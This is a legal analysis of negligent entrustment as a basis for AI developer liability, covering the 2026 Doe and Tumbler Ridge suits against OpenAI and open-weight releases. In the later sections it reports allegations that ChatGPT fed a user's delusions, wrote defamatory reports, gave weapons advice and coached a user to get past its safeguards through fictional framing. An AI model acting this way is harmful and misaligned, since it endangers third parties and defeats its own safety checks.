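# Negligent entrustment as a model for AI developer liability

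## What negligent entrustment is and where it came from

Negligent entrustment is a tort, a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue for damages. Someone commits it by supplying a dangerous thing to a person they know or should know is likely to harm others with it. Most of the case law is about cars and guns. Nearly every American state recognises the claim, and plaintiffs in two 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, have pleaded it by name.

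Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend for the evening. She has seen him drive home drunk more than once, and she knows he is going to a party. He drinks, drives, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the friend for his driving and the owner for her own carelessness in lending him the car.

To win against the owner, the cyclist has to prove five things. First, the owner supplied an instrument, here the car. Second, the borrower was unfit to have it. Third, the owner knew or had reason to know that he was unfit. Having reason to know means having information from which a reasonable person would infer that he was dangerous. Fourth, her carelessness was a proximate cause of the crash, meaning that the harm was closely enough connected to the careless act and was the kind of harm that made the act careless. Fifth, the cyclist suffered an actual injury. If the owner had lent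 the same car to a friend with a clean record who got drunk for the first time that night, the claim would fail, however bad the crash, because she would have had no reason to know that he was unfit.

### From a loaded gun to the family car

Lawyers usually start the history of negligent entrustment with an English case, *Dixon v Bell* (1816). After several robberies in the neighbourhood, a lodger kept a gun at his lodgings, loaded with printing type. He sent his servant, a girl of thirteen or fourteen, to fetch it, and asked the landlord to remove the priming first (the pinch of powder that sets off the main charge). The landlord did, but the gun still fired when the girl pointed it in play at a boy of eight or nine and pulled the trigger. The boy lost his right eye and two teeth, and the jury awarded his father £100.

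The father's written claim looks like a modern entrustment claim, since it alleged that the defendant knew the girl was too young and unfit to have custody of the gun. But the judges who refused a new trial focused on the condition of the gun, and on their reasoning the girl's age hardly matters. Lord Ellenborough held that a man who had loaded a gun ought to have made it safe, by firing it or drawing the charge. Justice Bayley added that taking out the priming still left a chance of stray powder in the touch-hole.

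The reading of *Dixon* as an entrustment case comes more from the trial and from later judges. In the Massachusetts case *Carter v. Towne* (1868), Gray recounted that Ellenborough had asked the jury whether it was negligent to entrust the gun to a servant of that age. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords case that is the foundation of modern British negligence law, Lord Atkin also described *Dixon* as an action for negligently entrusting a young servant with a gun.

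In the case before Gray, shopkeepers had allegedly sold two pounds of gunpowder to an eight-year-old who knew nothing about it, and the boy was badly hurt when it exploded. Taking these allegations as true, Gray saw no difference in principle between the sale and putting a razor into the hand of a baby in its cradle. A licence to sell gunpowder would have been no defence. The idea that a shop can be liable for selling to the wrong customer therefore dates back to at least 1868, well before the car.

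*Winn v. Haliday*, a 1915 Mississippi case, does not appear to be an entrustment decision, although popular accounts often name it as one of the first involving cars. Counsel quoted its reasoning at length in *Woods v. Clements* (1917), before the Mississippi Supreme Court. In that case, a father had put his seventeen-year-old son William in charge of driving and maintaining the family car. William was driving a party of young people to a baseball game when a horse took fright at the car and ran off with its buggy. The court held the father liable because William was acting as his servant, doing the driving his father had assigned to him. In *Dempsey v. Frazier* (1919), counsel quoted *Winn* as making a father liable whether or not he actually knew that his son was reckless. Knowledge, or at least reason to know, is central to an entrustment claim, so a rule that does not require it rests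 on some other ground.

The Mississippi Supreme Court understood *Winn* this way in 1917, when it cleared a father whose 22-year-old daughter had taken his business car out for a Sunday drive and hit another car. She was not his servant, and nobody had shown that she drove badly. But Mississippi soon applied entrustment to cars. Under the rule in *Herrman v. Maley* (1931), which draws on a 1924 decision, parents are liable for letting a child drive if they knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the child was incompetent.

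### The two Restatement sections

Tort law in the United States is mostly made by judges and varies from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, sets out the prevailing rules in Restatements, which consist of numbered sections with comments and examples. A section isn't binding until a court adopts it, but courts quote the sections often. Most modern opinions on negligent entrustment start from one of two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965.

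Section 308 is the general rule, which the Colorado Court of Appeals (1996) quoted in a case about a rifle. Anyone who controls a thing or an activity is negligent if they let another person use it or take part in it when they know, or should know, that the other person intends or is likely to put others at unreasonable risk. Section 390 covers anyone who supplies a chattel (a movable physical object), directly or through someone else, to a person whom the supplier "knows or has reason to know" to be likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities* (2018) notes that the official comments describe section 390 as a special application of section 308.

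The differences in wording can decide a case. Section 308 requires control. In the rifle case, the plaintiffs argued that the defendants had control because they were holding the gun for its owner, and the Colorado court disagreed. Section 390 does not require control, and its comments expressly include sellers and donors, who give up control when they hand the thing over. But section 390 covers only chattels, while section 308 covers any "thing" as well as activities.

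Section 390 also requires that the supplier know, or have reason to know, of the risk. In the Restatement, "reason to know" covers only what follows from information the supplier already has, while "should know" can include what a careful person would have found out by checking. A supplier under section 390 therefore has no general duty to investigate. Justice Vollack made this point in a separate opinion in *Peterson v. Halsted* (1992), a Colorado case about a car loan, objecting to any rule that would require lenders to investigate borrowers' lives. Many courts are less careful about the distinction and write "knew or should have known" in section 390 cases.

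### Who supplies, and who is unfit

The best-known case testing how far "supply" extends is from Vermont. Luella Wilson, an elderly widow, gave her grandnephew the money for a car. She knew he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs, and she had told the car salesman about the licence and the tests. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue*, she lent him $6,300. A few weeks later he drove off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana, and she faced $950,000 in liability to an injured passenger.

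Wilson had never owned the car or had any right to control it, and some courts would have rejected the claim against her for that reason. An Illinois court had refused to hold a father liable for selling a car to a son with a known drinking problem and no licence, and a Missouri court had found a garage not liable for returning a repaired car to its obviously drunk owner. Mahady, writing for the Vermont Supreme Court in *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), rejected that approach. He reasoned that the danger comes from carelessly handing over the car, and is just as great when ownership passes too. The defendant's relationship to the car is therefore only one factor for the jury. The court held that the trial judge had been right to let the jury decide the claim against Wilson, but should also have let it decide the claims against the dealer and the salesman.

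Colorado's court reached the opposite result in a case about financing a car. Donald Peterson had co-signed the loan for his daughter's Ford Bronco. He knew she had once hit a fire truck while drunk. Three years after the purchase she drove drunk through a stop sign, and she and two people in another car died. Lohr, writing for the majority, held that lending credit did not make the father a supplier under section 390, because people lend money and credit in too many different circumstances for one simple rule. He also concluded that the father was not liable under ordinary negligence, mainly because so much time had passed and the daughter was an independent adult of twenty-five. The gap of three years, against a few weeks in Vermont, may explain the different outcomes, but it doesn't explain why the two courts disagree about what counts as "supply".

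Florida has stretched the meaning of "entrustment" in a different way. One of its appeal courts upheld liability for a bystander who, during a fistfight, handed a gun to the man who owned it. That decision is among the precedents Anstead collected in *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp* (1997), the leading case on selling to someone who is drunk. Thomas Knapp, who said he had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer that day, bought a .22 rifle and a box of bullets at a K-Mart. The clerk gave him the required federal form, but nobody could read his handwriting, so the clerk filled out a second form and had Knapp initial the answers. Knapp drove back to the bar, followed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, forced her car off the road and shot her in the neck, leaving her quadriplegic.

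The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk. The plaintiff's experts testified that anyone who had drunk that much would have seemed drunk, and the jury believed them. An appeals court threw out the verdict, holding that Florida's criminal statutes on gun sales barred the claim. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed, holding that those statutes were purely criminal and did not limit a seller's civil liability. It held that under section 390, a shop that sells a gun to a buyer it knows to be drunk can be liable to a third person whom the buyer injures.

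Under the comments to section 390, which Anstead quoted, a recipient may be unfit because they belong to a class of people notoriously unable to use the thing safely, lack the necessary training, have misused such things before to the supplier's knowledge, or have a "propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it". The last ground is important because it covers competent people who intend harm.

Negligent entrustment has limits. Michigan's highest court refused to hold a shop liable when a customer took ammunition from a self-service shelf and later shot someone with it. Anstead distinguished that case partly because K-Mart's clerk had to fetch the rifle and help with the paperwork, and so dealt with Knapp in person. In a Vermont case, the seller of a snowmobile knew that the buyer was an alcoholic who had recently relapsed. On the facts alleged, the buyer was not drunk at the time of the sale,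 and nobody mentioned plans to drink. The court held that this fell far short of giving the seller reason to know that she would ride drunk. The car owner in the opening case is in a worse position than the snowmobile seller because she had watched her friend do the same thing that hurt the cyclist.

### Neighbouring torts

Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of a relationship such as employment, even when one is not at fault. The car's owner is not vicariously liable for her friend's driving because he was not working for her, although statutes in some states make owners answer for anyone they allow to drive. She would be liable if he had been her employee making deliveries, even if he had a spotless record. A plaintiff can plead both vicarious liability and negligent entrustment. In *Gooch v. Dillard* (1940), a drunk driver hit a horse-drawn wagon, and the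 wagon's owner sued a man named Gooch, claiming both that the driver was his servant and that Gooch had supplied the car knowing the driver was likely to be drunk.

The distinction also affects how much the supplier pays. In *Ali v. Fisher*, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that negligently entrusting a car did not make its owner liable for the driver's negligence as well, so the owner did not owe all of the damages.

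Negligent hiring is closer to negligent entrustment, because it too depends on the defendant's own carelessness about a dangerous person. The careless act is giving that person a job. If the owner ran a courier firm and hired the friend without checking his driving record, the cyclist might sue her for negligent hiring, and also for entrustment if she gave him a van. A firm can be liable for negligent hiring even if it supplies nothing dangerous, as when it hires a violent doorman who uses only his fists. The owner in the opening case can be liable for entrustment without employing anyone.

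Product liability covers harm caused by a defect in a product or by missing warnings. Nothing was wrong with the borrowed car. If its brakes had failed because of a faulty part, the cyclist would have a claim against the manufacturer, and the friend's drinking would not affect whether the part was defective. The gun in *Dixon* worked, and the problem was who had it. Lord Macmillan, also in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, discussed *Dixon* alongside an 1837 case in which a dealer had knowingly sold a defective gun and the buyer's son recovered damages.

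### When someone else commits the crime

Knapp's shooting was a deliberate crime, and an obvious defence for K-Mart is that he alone was responsible. Courts in older cases often described this as a later wrongdoer breaking the chain of causation. But under the test in *Horan v. Inhabitants of Watertown* (1914), a Massachusetts case, the later act does not break the chain if the defendant ought to have anticipated it as reasonably likely, not just possible. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) applies the same idea to crime. If the likelihood of a third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless, even a criminal act does not relieve the defendant of liability.

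This makes sense for entrustment in particular. The reason not to sell a rifle to a drunk man is that he may shoot someone. If the shooting automatically released the shop from liability, the duty would not apply in the cases it is meant to cover.

Some claims still fail for lack of proximate cause. The gunpowder case went to trial, and the evidence showed that the boy's parents, or his aunt in their absence, had had charge of the powder for more than a week before the explosion. The court held in *Carter v. Towne* (1870) that the sale was therefore no longer the proximate cause. The harm must also result from the person's unfitness. In the Vermont case, the evidence tended to show that the grandnephew's inexperience had contributed to the accident. If the friend in the opening case had driven home sober and the cyclist had swerved in front of him too late for anyone to brake, the friend's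 history of drunk driving would not have caused the crash.

### What the special doctrine adds

The American Law Institute's newer Restatement (Third) treats much of this as ordinary negligence. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, improper conduct by someone else. The comments treat entrustment as one example, and leaving the keys in a car in an area with many thieves could be another. On this view, the jury weighs how likely the misuse was, how bad it could be and how great a burden preventing it would have been, so a separate tort of negligent entrustment looks almost unnecessary. Mahady came close to this position when he treated the defendant's relationship to the car as just one factor.

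Lohr best explained why courts keep the name. In a negligence case, the judge must first decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty. That can take a long argument about the risk, the social value of the defendant's conduct, the burden of preventing the harm and the consequences of imposing that burden. Courts have already settled that question for facts that fit section 390, so a plaintiff who proves the supply, the unfitness and the knowledge has established both duty and breach. If the facts don't fit, as with Peterson's co-signed loan, the plaintiff can still sue in ordinary negligence but has to argue for the duty from the beginning.

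So the doctrine is a shortcut, and how much it helps a plaintiff depends on how closely the facts resemble a supplier handing a car or a gun to a particular person they knew something about. It has mostly concerned the moment of handover, but some suppliers can take the thing back. Lohr cited his own opinion of the same day, *Casebolt v. Cowan* (1992), for the proposition that a supplier who keeps control may, in some circumstances, have a duty to take reasonable steps to end the entrustment.

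## Giving a known dangerous user access to a chatbot

OpenAI can monitor a ChatGPT account and close it at any moment, because the model runs on the company's own computers and the user only sends it messages. This arrangement, called hosted access, puts OpenAI in much the same position as the supplier in *Casebolt* who keeps control. Both of the 2026 lawsuits rely on that control. In one, OpenAI closed a man's account and then gave it back to him. In the other, it closed a young woman's account and she opened a new one.

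### Doe v. OpenAI

A woman using the pseudonym Jane Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 9 April 2026. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed by Edelson PC, includes six claims. Negligent entrustment is the first, followed by others including ordinary negligence and product liability. The facts below are her allegations. She has not seen the user's chat logs, so her lawyers reconstructed events from emails he copied her on, documents he sent her and the changes she saw in him.

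The user is Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of using GPT-4o heavily, a ChatGPT model OpenAI has since retired, he believed that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of clinical-looking reports on her character. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

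On 28 August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed it. He appealed. OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day, telling him that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no more requests. The next day it told him that it had closed the account incorrectly. It apologised and restored his access. He then complained to the safety team that his paid subscription was still missing. In his emails he linked to a report that named Doe in full, and he claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. OpenAI restored the subscription as well.

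Doe wrote to the company herself on 13 November. She identified the user by name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. Someone at the support address replied that this was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. In the following weeks he left her threatening voicemails, and in early January he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

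On this account, OpenAI supplied the instrument when it restored his access, and kept supplying it by leaving the account open. His record of misuse made him unfit, and OpenAI knew this from the flag, his emails and Doe's notice. Doe's injuries are severe emotional distress and damage to her reputation and working life.

The evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger is uneven, though. The August flag was about weapons, and Doe is suing over stalking, so OpenAI can argue that the flag concerned a different kind of harm. The bomb-threat charges are only a partial answer to that argument. Doe also alleges that a human reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but her evidence for the title is a screenshot the user sent around 25 September, almost four weeks after the restoration. The conversation may not have existed when the reviewer checked the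 account.

Doe's own notice is much better evidence, because it described the harm she was suffering. But by her account, he had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months when she sent it, so many of the reports were already out. The threats that followed came mostly by phone and text. ChatGPT's clearest role in them was converting a message that said there was no evidence Doe was alive into Base64, a simple text encoding that free websites can also produce.

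The type of injury may also matter. Section 390 of the Restatement makes a supplier liable for "physical harm", and Doe does not claim any. Section 308 refers more broadly to harm to others, and her lawyers seem to have written the claim with it in mind, since they allege that OpenAI controlled access and "should have known" of the danger. Even so, courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely emotional or economic loss. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to such losses when a model acts much as a serious human wrongdoer would, a change he says they have yet to make.

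### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse had flagged her account in June 2025, and that the company had banned her without telling the police. She had opened a second account after the ban.

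*M.G. v. Altman*, filed in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026, concerns a twelve-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar shot in the head and neck. Its theory of "re-entrustment" is that OpenAI took the chatbot away from someone it knew to be dangerous and then let her have it again. OpenAI allegedly supplied the chatbot through Van Rootselaar's second account, knowing from the first that she was dangerous. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the first account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

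OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the attack. If true, that is a strong defense against the claim of re-entrustment. The clerk who sold Knapp his rifle dealt with a drunk man in person, whereas signing up for ChatGPT is more like taking ammunition from the self-service shelf in the Michigan case.

The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI knew the person but failed to connect her to the new account, and that it may already have had the information to do so. The lawsuit should bring out the relevant facts, such as whether she reused an email address, phone number or device, and whether her new conversations triggered the same scans. If so, OpenAI arguably had reason to know, but the theory is weak if she hid her identity well. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose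 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence, but plaintiffs can use it to show that the measure was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

The allegation that OpenAI should have called the police has drawn the most attention, and Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so. Negligent entrustment, however, concerns giving a person access. The doctrine requires a supplier to take the instrument away, and OpenAI did that with the first account.

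Many more people have sued since April. Thirty students, teachers and others who were at the school filed complaints on 2 September, as OPB reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). With the provincial government and the school district, the total reached 41.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. The victims, police, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are there, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. In one, quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company asserts that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based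 there.

The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs. But M.G.'s mother had first sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, as Patriquin (2026) reported in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, which makes it harder to call the courts there unsuitable. OpenAI invokes the province's interests, but the province has itself chosen to sue in California, as Weichel (2026) described in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The evidence for an entrustment claim is split, because the people who can say what OpenAI knew are in California and most of the people who can say why the shooting happened are in British Columbia.

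On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits on broader grounds, including free speech and the absence of any duty to warn the police. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of the chat logs and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order described the motions as still pending, so she had apparently not decided whether any of the claims could go ahead.

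### Is an account something a company supplies?

Section 390 covers chattels, and a ChatGPT account isn't one, since OpenAI keeps the model and sends back text. A court could read "chattel" broadly, as courts have done with "supply", but plaintiffs have an easier route in section 308, which isn't limited to chattels. Under that section, a defendant can permit someone to use a thing without giving it up, as a go-kart track clearly does when it lets a drunk man drive one of its karts. Section 308 does require control, but that is easy to show because OpenAI can suspend, restrict or restore any account.

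OpenAI's best reply is probably that this argument would also make telephone companies and email providers liable, since they keep control of accounts and some of their customers are stalkers. People don't generally consider a phone line a dangerous instrument, even though stalkers often use phones. A chatbot also has many uses, and a dangerous person may use it mostly for recipes and tax questions.

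Doe can answer that a phone company doesn't write what its callers say. ChatGPT wrote the reports, invented the scores and made up a citation style to make the reports look professional. This is a good answer, but it shifts some of the blame from the customer to the product. Doe alleges that GPT-4o's design fed the man's delusions and made him more dangerous, which is quite unlike lending a sound car to a known drunk. The two theories are compatible, since an owner can lend a car with bad brakes to a drunk driver. But the more the case depends on the design, the less entrustment adds to Doe's product liability claims.

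A developer's continuing control over access should also help the plaintiffs on the question of burden. Luella Wilson could not easily have recovered the car she had paid for. OpenAI closed the account of Doe's stalker within a day, so it can hardly argue that closing it again would have been difficult.

Deciding which accounts to close is harder. Automated flags will catch novelists, researchers and people in distress as well as dangerous users, and a careful company should restore accounts it closed by mistake. OpenAI could say that it was correcting such a mistake in August. The man was obsessed with breathing and asphyxiation, and material like that might set off a weapons classifier even when no weapon is involved. If a reviewer reached that conclusion honestly and on reasonable grounds, restoring the account looks like ordinary error correction. That would not excuse leaving the account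 open after Doe's notice in November, when the company had the victim's name and a description of the abuse.

### Duty, speech and causation

Usually nobody has a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI falls within an exception. He relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. McIntyre reported that OpenAI denies any duty to warn the police.

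Entrustment offers plaintiffs a way around this dispute because it requires OpenAI only to stop providing the service to a person it has reason to think dangerous, not to warn anyone. That duty is easier to defend because it concerns the company's own conduct, but it also gives the plaintiffs less. OpenAI would have satisfied it by keeping Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT altogether without telling anyone, and she might then have used another company's chatbot.

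OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Plaintiffs who plead entrustment can add that they are challenging the decision to give a person an account, whatever the chatbot wrote, but a jury would still have to consider the content because it was largely what made the account dangerous. Liability for keeping suspicious customers would also give companies a reason to cut off many people who have done nothing wrong. The First Amendment defence looks weaker against Doe, since threats and defamation receive far less protection than ordinary speech.

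Causation is probably the biggest obstacle in the Tumbler Ridge cases. When someone supplies a car that hits a cyclist or a rifle that shoots someone, the thing they supplied causes the injury. Van Rootselaar killed with guns that OpenAI did not supply. Entrustment law allows some distance between the thing supplied and the injury. The Vermont court, for example, let a jury consider Wilson's gift of money for a car, but that money at least bought the car that caused the harm.

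To strengthen their case, the plaintiffs need to show that ChatGPT helped her plan the attack, helped her arm herself or strengthened her resolve. Some of the reported material supports this. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made on a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. It also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get past its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction, as CP24 recounted. Corley's order refers to conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives or other weapons. It matters a great deal whether she used any of this in the attack and which account she was using when she received it. Advice from the first account, before the ban, does little to support a claim about re-entrustment.

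Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong, which may help the plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks this version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs. It would also help them only if they first showed that restoring access was negligent because it raised the risk of violence. OpenAI could still point to the user's mental health, her access to guns and the failures of local institutions, which may be one reason it is so keen to have the cases heard where the evidence on those subjects is.

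### The incentive not to look

Both cases rely on what OpenAI learned by scanning its users' conversations. Without the weapons classifier, there would have been no flag in August, and Doe would have only the emails and her notice to show what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's employees might never have read Van Rootselaar's conversations without the misuse scans. A rival that ran no scans would have a better defence to negligent entrustment than OpenAI, although its service would be more dangerous.

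Ramakrishnan describes a general version of this problem. A company that investigates its product's risks can use the record to show that it took care, but plaintiffs can use the same record as evidence that the product caused harm and that the company knew it might. That evidence can expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. Regulators can make carmakers and chemical firms test and disclose, but AI developers mostly don't face such regulators, so Ramakrishnan expects them to be more tempted to avoid finding out. The argument is about testing models and disclosing their dangers, but it extends easily to monitoring users. Doe cites OpenAI's own flag and its rejection of the appeal to allege "conscious disregard" for her safety.

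Entrustment may make the incentive worse than ordinary negligence does. Under ordinary negligence, a company can ask the jury to weigh its whole monitoring programme, including the thousands of cases it handled well. Entrustment leaves less room for that, so a single flag that a reviewer misjudged can seriously weaken the company's defence.

The obvious fix is to hold companies to what they should have known, so that a company that chose not to scan could be liable for missing what reasonable scanning would have found. This works only if courts follow section 308, since section 390 requires at least "reason to know". Even then, a jury would need some idea of what reasonable monitoring looks like, and the industry has no settled standard. If a company kept few records, plaintiffs would have little evidence of what a scan would have shown. Punitive damages would still mostly fall on companies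 that actually knew. A strict version of the rule would also push companies to read everyone's private conversations, a much larger intrusion than the inquiries into borrowers' lives that Vollack objected to in Colorado.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or who hire no independent investigators. A similar penalty for ignoring users' misuse would make ignorance more expensive. However, Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully solve the problem, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. Another proposal in the same article doesn't depend on what the company knew about a particular user. If a model validates the clearly false beliefs of an evidently psychotic person, courts could treat that as a malfunction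 from which a jury may infer negligence. Doe could use such a rule even if OpenAI had never flagged anyone.

Written notice from a victim also avoids much of the problem. OpenAI learned what Doe told it on 13 November without scanning any conversations, and would have learned it even with its classifiers switched off. A company could make complaints harder to submit, but a court would readily see that as careless. A rule requiring companies to investigate credible, specific complaints would be narrower than a duty to monitor everyone, and would resemble the older cases in which someone had told a supplier about a particular person. It would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case, where the warning came from OpenAI's own systems.

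## Releasing model weights to everyone, including likely misusers

A developer that releases open weights posts a model's trained parameters online, where anyone can download, run and modify them. It has no accounts to close and usually doesn't know who its users are. Doe and the Tumbler Ridge families can point to one person whom OpenAI's own systems had flagged. Someone hurt by a downloader usually can't, so an entrustment claim would have to rest on what the developer knows about downloaders in general. It would run like this:

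1. Some of the people who download the weights will foreseeably misuse them.
2. The developer knows this.
3. Supplying a dangerous thing to a group that the supplier knows to contain misusers is negligent entrustment.
4. So the developer is liable for the harm the misusers do.

The first two steps are plausible for any capable model with a large audience. The third is doubtful because it replaces knowledge about a particular person with a statistic about a group. A dealer who sells ten thousand cars a year can be nearly certain that some buyers will drive drunk, but selling a car to a sober, licensed customer still isn't careless. Courts have ruled on versions of this step in cases about rifles, handguns and slingshots.

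### Rifles, handguns and slingshots

In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), the Supreme Court of Connecticut considered a lawsuit over the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, where Adam Lanza killed twenty children and six staff members with a semi-automatic rifle. The families who sued alleged that Remington made the rifle, a distributor resold it, and a shop sold it to Lanza's mother. They did not allege that she was likely to misuse it, and they expressly disclaimed any criticism of the shop's staff for selling it to her.

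The families offered the court two ways around this problem. One was to make a supplier liable whenever the rifle would foreseeably end up with someone dangerous, whoever that was. The other relied on the Restatement's rule that a recipient can be unfit because of the class they belong to. The families argued that gun buyers sometimes share their guns with young male relatives, and that young men sometimes use such guns in mass shootings.

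Justice Palmer, writing for the court, rejected both. He accepted that some classes of people, such as young children and the blind, are unfit to drive, so lending a car to one of them can be careless even if the lender knows nothing else about that person. But the families relied on a "small subset" of buyers who share their guns and a "much smaller subset" of young men who kill. They did not claim that gun buyers or young men usually or even often misuse rifles. Palmer reasoned that their theory would make every sale of such a rifle to a civilian negligent entrustment.

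The same objection applies to open weights, since most downloaders are not misusers either. The analogy is imperfect, because Palmer also stressed how remote Remington was from Lanza, whereas a criminal may download weights directly from the developer. That makes the developer look more like the shop than like Remington. But Palmer also cited *Phillips v. Lucky Gunner* (2015), in which a federal court in Colorado rejected the theory that unmediated online sales of hazardous items are negligent entrustment, and offering weights on a download page is very similar to such sales.

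New York's highest court rejected an entrustment claim against handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). The Second Circuit, which had referred the question to that court, then held in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001) that the makers owed crime victims no duty of reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns. But the New York court left an opening. *Soto Amicus Brief* (Engstrom, Lahav and colleagues, 2017), from thirteen law professors supporting the Sandy Hook families, notes that the court thought entrustment "might well support" a duty on makers who supply distributors they know, or should know, are behaving unreasonably. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the court in *Williams v. Beemiller* later explained *Hamilton v. Beretta* as a case in which the plaintiffs could not connect particular makers to the wrongdoers.

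The AI equivalent might be a developer that kept sending unreleased weights to a firm it knew was selling fraud tools built on earlier ones. That would be a conventional entrustment claim, because the developer would know of misuse by a particular recipient.

Only the slingshot case, *Moning v. Alfono* (Supreme Court of Michigan, 1977), gives the third step much support. Eleven-year-old Joseph Alfono bought two ten-cent slingshots and gave one to his twelve-year-old friend Royal Moning. A pellet from Joseph's slingshot ricocheted into Royal's eye and blinded it. Royal sued the manufacturer, the wholesaler and the shop.

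The court voted three to two to send the case back for a jury to decide. Justice Levin treated entrustment as an ordinary application of negligence principles, so he asked whether the risk of marketing slingshots directly to children outweighed the value. An expert had testified that these slingshots could fire at more than 350 miles an hour, and slingshots seriously injured hundreds of schoolchildren a year. The companies could have sold only to adults, leaving someone who knew the child to decide whether he was mature enough. Levin thought reasonable people could disagree about the balance.

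He also set a limit, saying that a court would not let a jury hold a carmaker liable for every road injury just because the carmaker could foresee some 50,000 deaths a year, since society has decided that the benefits of cars outweigh the risk.

Who the buyers were helps explain why Michigan and Connecticut reached different results. The Michigan companies were selling to children, and the immaturity that made the sales risky is typical of children. The gun companies were selling to adults, very few of whom would go on to hurt anyone. Distance doesn't explain the difference, because the slingshot manufacturer still had to face a jury even though two other companies stood between it and the boy who bought the slingshots. The two courts also disagreed about what entrustment is. Palmer treated it as a rule with a fixed requirement about the recipient, so a judge could dismiss a claim that didn't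 meet it, while Levin treated it as one form of carelessness for a jury to weigh.

A general-purpose model is more like the rifles than the slingshots in the make-up of the group that receives it. It would be closer to the slingshots if the developer had trained it for fraud and advertised it on a criminal forum. The Sandy Hook families' one surviving theory was similar, alleging that Remington had promoted the rifle to civilians for military-style attacks on their enemies. The court let the families try to prove this, mainly under a state law on unfair trade practices.

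Michigan courts have not settled how far *Moning* extends. In *King v. R G Industries, Inc*, a court refused to extend it to cheap handguns because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the makers deliberately marketed them to known criminals. In July 2024, another court found that a negligence claim was analogous to *Moning*. The seller, JSD, asked that court to reconsider, arguing that *Moning* covers only products marketed "directly to children" (JSD, 2024).

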